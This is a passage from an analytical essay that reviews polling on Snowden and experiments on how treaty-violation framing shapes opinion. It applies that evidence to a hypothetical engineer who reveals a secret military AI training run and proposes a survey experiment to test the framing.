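| Quinnipiac University | 28 June–8 July | 2,014 registered voters | Whistle-blower: 55% | Traitor: 34% |

Snowden did best when the alternative to "traitor" was "whistle-blower", a word that people could accept without admiring him. When the alternative was "hero", two-thirds chose neither label. A HuffPost/YouGov poll in early July used no labels, and 38 per cent said he had done the wrong thing while 33 per cent said the right thing, according to Reason's *More Americans Now Think Edward Snowden Did The Wrong Thing* (2013). He was therefore 5 points behind in that poll but 21 points ahead in Quinnipiac's at about the same time. Some of the difference may come from the polling method, since 29 per cent were unsure in the HuffPost/YouGov poll and only 11 per cent gave Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers no answer.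 But anyone who cites a single poll as evidence that the public would side with or against the engineer should also give the wording of its question.

Many people also judged the leak separately from whether the leaker should be punished. In the June survey by Pew Research Center, 54 per cent wanted the government to prosecute, including 59 per cent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats. Motel (2014) reports in *NSA coverage wins Pulitzer, but Americans remain divided on Snowden leaks* that support for prosecution had reached 56 per cent by January 2014, while 43 per cent said the leaks had harmed the public interest. At least 13 per cent of Americans therefore wanted a prosecution without believing that the leaks had harmed the public interest.

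Here too, results varied between pollsters. In a YouGov poll from August 2013, only 26 per cent supported prosecuting Snowden (PRI, 2013). The engineer could reasonably hope for some public sympathy, but should not expect it to prevent a trial.

### Party, age and time

Views of leaks depend partly on who is in power. In March 2007, under a Republican president, Pew Research Center found that among people who knew what a leak was, 53 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans thought leaks generally served the public interest. In June 2013, under a Democratic president, Gallup found that more Republicans thought Snowden had done the right thing than the wrong thing, while more Democrats thought he had done the wrong thing.

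Partisans can also change their minds about the same leaker. YouGov's *A plurality (36%) of Americans support the prosecution of Julian Assange* reports that Republicans viewed WikiLeaks favourably in May 2017, by 42 to 31 per cent, after it published Democratic National Committee emails. Their opinion later turned clearly negative. If the engineer exposed a run ordered by an unpopular government, opposition voters might well praise the report without caring about the treaty, and might stop once their own party took office.

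Age divided opinion on Snowden more than party did. Quinnipiac University found that 68 per cent of voters under 30 called him a whistle-blower, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Republicans were only 6 points more likely than Democrats to call him one. Motel notes a similar age gap in 1971, when 66 per cent of adults under 30 approved of publishing the Pentagon Papers but only 49 per cent of those aged 50 or over did.

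Opinion of Snowden's leaks also moved quickly. In Pew Research Center polls, the share who said the leaks served the public interest fell from 49 per cent in June 2013 to 34 per cent in early November, when 55 per cent said they had done harm. By January the favourable share was back at 45 per cent. Between June and November, Snowden had accepted asylum in Russia and newspapers had reported that the NSA spied on allied leaders. Either might explain the fall, but the polls cannot show which did. Quinnipiac repeated its question in late July and got the same result, 55 to 34, but voters had answered before he accepted the Russian offer (Quinnipiac University, 2013).

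Snowden's case also gives some indication of how the public responds when a court finds a secret programme unlawful. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records. YouGov later asked whether the leak was right or wrong, and no answer drew more than 37 per cent of 2,937 adults (YouGov, 2016) or 39 per cent of 9,401 adults (YouGov, 2022). If most people judged leakers by whether they had exposed illegality, most should have backed him after the ruling, but perhaps few of them had heard of it. The engineer might face the same problem, because a finding that the run broke the treaty would help only if people at home knew about it.

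### Does breaking a treaty make a policy less popular?

Several experiments have isolated the effect of a treaty, which polls about leakers cannot do. Each described the same policy to all participants but told only some of them that it violated international law.

*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace, 2013) tested this on attitudes toward the torture of captured combatants, which the Convention Against Torture forbids. Mentioning the law changed opinion by about 6 per cent, according to *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion* (Chilton, 2014). Chilton then ran an experiment with wording closer to the compliance argument.

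In April 2013 Chilton recruited 1,859 people online and described the long periods that American prisoners can spend in solitary confinement. Everyone read that supporters consider the practice necessary for discipline and safety. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that critics say it violates prisoners' human rights, and a third also read that critics say it violates "international human rights treaties that the United States has signed". All of them then used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate a proposal to end the practice except in extreme cases.

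Average support was 4.13 with no argument from critics, 4.13 with the human rights argument and 4.34 with the treaty argument. Judging by the confidence intervals Chilton gives, the treaty argument increased support by about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.12). A random person from the treaty group would be more supportive than a random person from the group that read no criticism about 53 per cent of the time. The effect is roughly a quarter of the size that Waytz and colleagues first reported for their fairness essays. But the one-sentence treaty argument raised average support and a moral argument of the same length did not, so an engineer who wants to persuade the public should probably mention the treaty as well as the danger.

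Chilton also tested possible reasons for the effect. After the experiment, he asked participants whether the United States should change its policies to honour its international commitments, whether solitary confinement is immoral, and whether the treatment of prisoners should meet international standards. Only the answers about international standards helped explain the effect, and they accounted for about half of it.

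This result is awkward for the compliance argument, which appeals to the country's own promise rather than to standards other countries share. But the test was weak, because one sentence about prisons is unlikely to change what someone thinks about honouring treaties in general. Chilton also wrote "signed" instead of "ratified" to avoid sounding technical, although the United States had ratified those treaties. His experiment therefore cannot show whether people care that their own legislature approved a treaty.

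Party affected the results differently in the two studies. Wallace found Republicans less responsive to international law. In Chilton's sample, the treaty argument raised Republicans' support for the reform from 3.31 to 3.74. Democrats' support rose only from 4.45 to 4.62, which could be due to chance. Democrats may have had less room to increase their support because most already favoured the reform.

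Solitary confinement is a domestic matter that involves no foreign rival, but Kreps and Wallace (2016) studied drone strikes, a security policy that most Americans supported, in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in September 2013, according to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Criticism from international organisations and campaign groups reduced support for the strikes, though Just Security notes that only some of the legal objections did so. Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* adds that legal criticism from international organisations influenced people more than the government's assurances that the strikes were lawful and effective.

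So a treaty body that inspected the site and announced a breach might persuade more people than the engineer could alone. But if a ministry could say that a rival was breaking the treaty too, it would have a stronger reply than the government had over drones. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (Chilton, 2015) found only qualified support for the idea that public opinion pushes democracies to obey the laws of war, and the effect depended on whether people expected the other side to obey them as well. Soviet officers reassured Ken Alibek by telling him that the Americans were cheating, and the same claim might work as well on voters.

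### The backlash in Turkey

Reminding people of international law can also make them more hostile to what it requires. *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree 2020) describes a study of 1,335 Turkish citizens, interviewed face to face in September 2017. According to the study's registered plan, *International Law and Attitudes Toward Refugees* (Cope 2017), interviewers described an imaginary policy of refusing entry to all new Syrian refugees and told some participants, but not others, that international norms applied. Those reminded of refugee law became less willing to accept refugees.

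Turkey was already sheltering about three million Syrians, so many people may have taken the reminder as a demand from foreigners who were doing less. Similar resentment may explain why German newspapers accepted treason verdicts against people who exposed breaches of Versailles. The American experiments concerned rules that placed no burden on most participants. An AI treaty could produce either reaction, depending on whether voters thought it protected them or held their country back while others moved ahead. If voters resented the treaty, the engineer might do better to talk about the danger of the run or the ministry's deception of parliament.

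*Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* lists some general weaknesses of this research. The experiments mostly use imaginary cases, give people a single piece of information and measure their reaction almost immediately. Most participants have been American.

Another problem is that these studies measure opinions of a policy, not of the person who exposed it. Opposition to a policy can grow without any rise in support for exposing it. Motel reports that disapproval of the NSA programme rose from 44 per cent in July 2013 to 53 per cent in January 2014, yet the share who thought Snowden's leaks served the public interest was slightly lower that January than it had been the previous June. Voters who turned against the secret run might still not forgive the engineer who exposed it.

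### Criticising one's own group

In 2002 the Australian psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues showed Australians unflattering remarks about Australians. Participants took the same remarks better when they believed the speaker was Australian rather than foreign. In later work with Armin Imani, Hornsey found that foreigners did no better if they had long experience of the country. Insiders did better because listeners thought they meant to be constructive.

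The compliance argument might therefore affect how people see the engineer even if it does not change their view of the run. An engineer who says "we promised this, and we should keep our word" sounds attached to the country, while one who says that humanity must stop a reckless state could sound like an outsider. This is an inference, since none of these studies mentioned a treaty.

Insiders can lose their advantage by choosing the wrong audience. In *Keeping It In-House* (2005), Hornsey and colleagues found that people were more tolerant of a fellow member who criticised the group privately than of one who made the same criticism to outsiders. *Keeping It to Ourselves*, by Tracey Elder, Robbie Sutton and Karen Douglas, examined the size and composition of the audience the same year and also found that reactions depended on who was listening. Conflict can remove the advantage too. When Amarina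 Ariyanto, Hornsey and Cindy Gallois reminded Indonesians of violence between Muslims and Christians, people no longer treated critics from their own religion more kindly than critics from the other one.

All these participants were judging opinions about their group rather than leaked secrets that might help an enemy, and the critics had broken no promise by speaking. The preference for keeping criticism inside the group would presumably be stronger in the engineer's case, especially during a crisis with a rival.

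### How each recipient would affect the reception

On this evidence, the public would be most tolerant if the engineer had gone to an inspector general or a member of parliament, because the criticism would have stayed inside the country. Ponting's acquittal fits this pattern, although his jurors never explained their verdict. A domestic report may also stay secret for years, and the public would judge the engineer only if it came out. Even then, having tried this channel first would help show good intentions.

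A disclosure to a newspaper reaches foreigners as well as fellow citizens. The Snowden polls suggest that the public would be divided over it and would view the newspaper more favourably than its source. In Gallup's June 2013 poll, 59 per cent said that the Guardian and the Washington Post were right to publish, while 44 per cent said that Snowden was right to give them the information. Public support for the story would therefore not necessarily mean support for the engineer.

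The public's reaction is hardest to predict when the engineer reports to the treaty body. Its inspectors are outsiders in the sense that mattered in Hornsey's experiments, but the engineer's country belongs to the organisation and helped to create it. People who think of the treaty as their own might see the report as almost internal. Those who resent the treaty would probably see little difference between its inspectors and a foreign government.

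William Evan, a sociologist who contributed to Melman's study of disarmament inspection, arranged the only poll that comes close to this situation. In 1958 pollsters in six countries asked people to imagine a worldwide inspection organisation. They then asked whether people would report to it if they knew someone in their own country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. Overall, most said they would.

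This suggests that many people did not regard telling an international inspectorate as treachery, at least when they feared nuclear war. But "someone" could mean either a criminal gang or a defence ministry, and respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster that they would report. The answers also do not show how people would treat a neighbour who had reported. Fewer people might have agreed if the question had said that their own government was making the weapons and that other governments would read the report.

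The public would almost certainly react worst to a report made to a rival government. The engineer would be criticizing the state to outsiders during a conflict, and the ministry could easily question the engineer's motives. Accepting money or asylum from the rival would make this worse, even if the engineer had no other safe place to go. Public approval of Snowden recovered somewhat after he settled in Russia, so the damage may not be permanent. But as far as the public record shows, he had given his documents to journalists, not to the Russian government.

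### An experiment that would test the framing

None of these studies combines AI, a treaty breach and a citizen who reveals it. Adding their results together would be a mistake, because a treaty argument that slightly reduces support for a prison policy may not increase support for a person the government calls a traitor. A survey experiment could test the combination fairly cheaply.

Researchers would describe an engineer who had revealed a very large, secret military training run in the participant's own country. They would assign people at random to one of these versions:

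- the run was secret, with no mention of a treaty
- the run was secret, and critics said it was dangerous
- the run broke an international treaty on AI
- the run broke a treaty that the national legislature had voted to ratify and had made part of the country's own law.

The second version would test whether any argument against the run helps the engineer, as Chilton's human rights version did for solitary confinement. Comparing the last two versions would test the compliance argument itself, because both mention a broken treaty but only one presents it as the country's own law.

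The researchers would also randomly assign each participant one of the four recipients. Half the participants would read a statement by the defence minister that a rival was already cheating. Everyone would then say whether the engineer had done the right thing, whether prosecutors should bring charges and whether the run should continue. They should choose between "traitor" and "whistleblower" last, so that the labels could not influence their other answers.

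The study would need a large sample. Suppose that mentioning ratification improved opinion of the engineer by 0.12 standard deviations, as much as the treaty sentence helped prison reform. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the two versions (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.12)²). To detect an equally large difference in the effect between a report to the treaty body and a report to a rival, they would need about 8,700 people across those four combinations of version and recipient alone. They should also repeat the study in a country where the treaty is unpopular, since the Turkish result suggests that the framing could backfire there.

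In *National Security Whistleblowing*, Joseph (2018) registered a plan for a survey experiment based on the theory that harsh punishment encourages honest reports when outsiders cannot verify them. If the public reasons this way, people might trust an engineer who risked life in prison more than one whom the treaty protected. Drafters would still have good reasons to protect insiders, but a protected engineer might need stronger evidence to convince the public.
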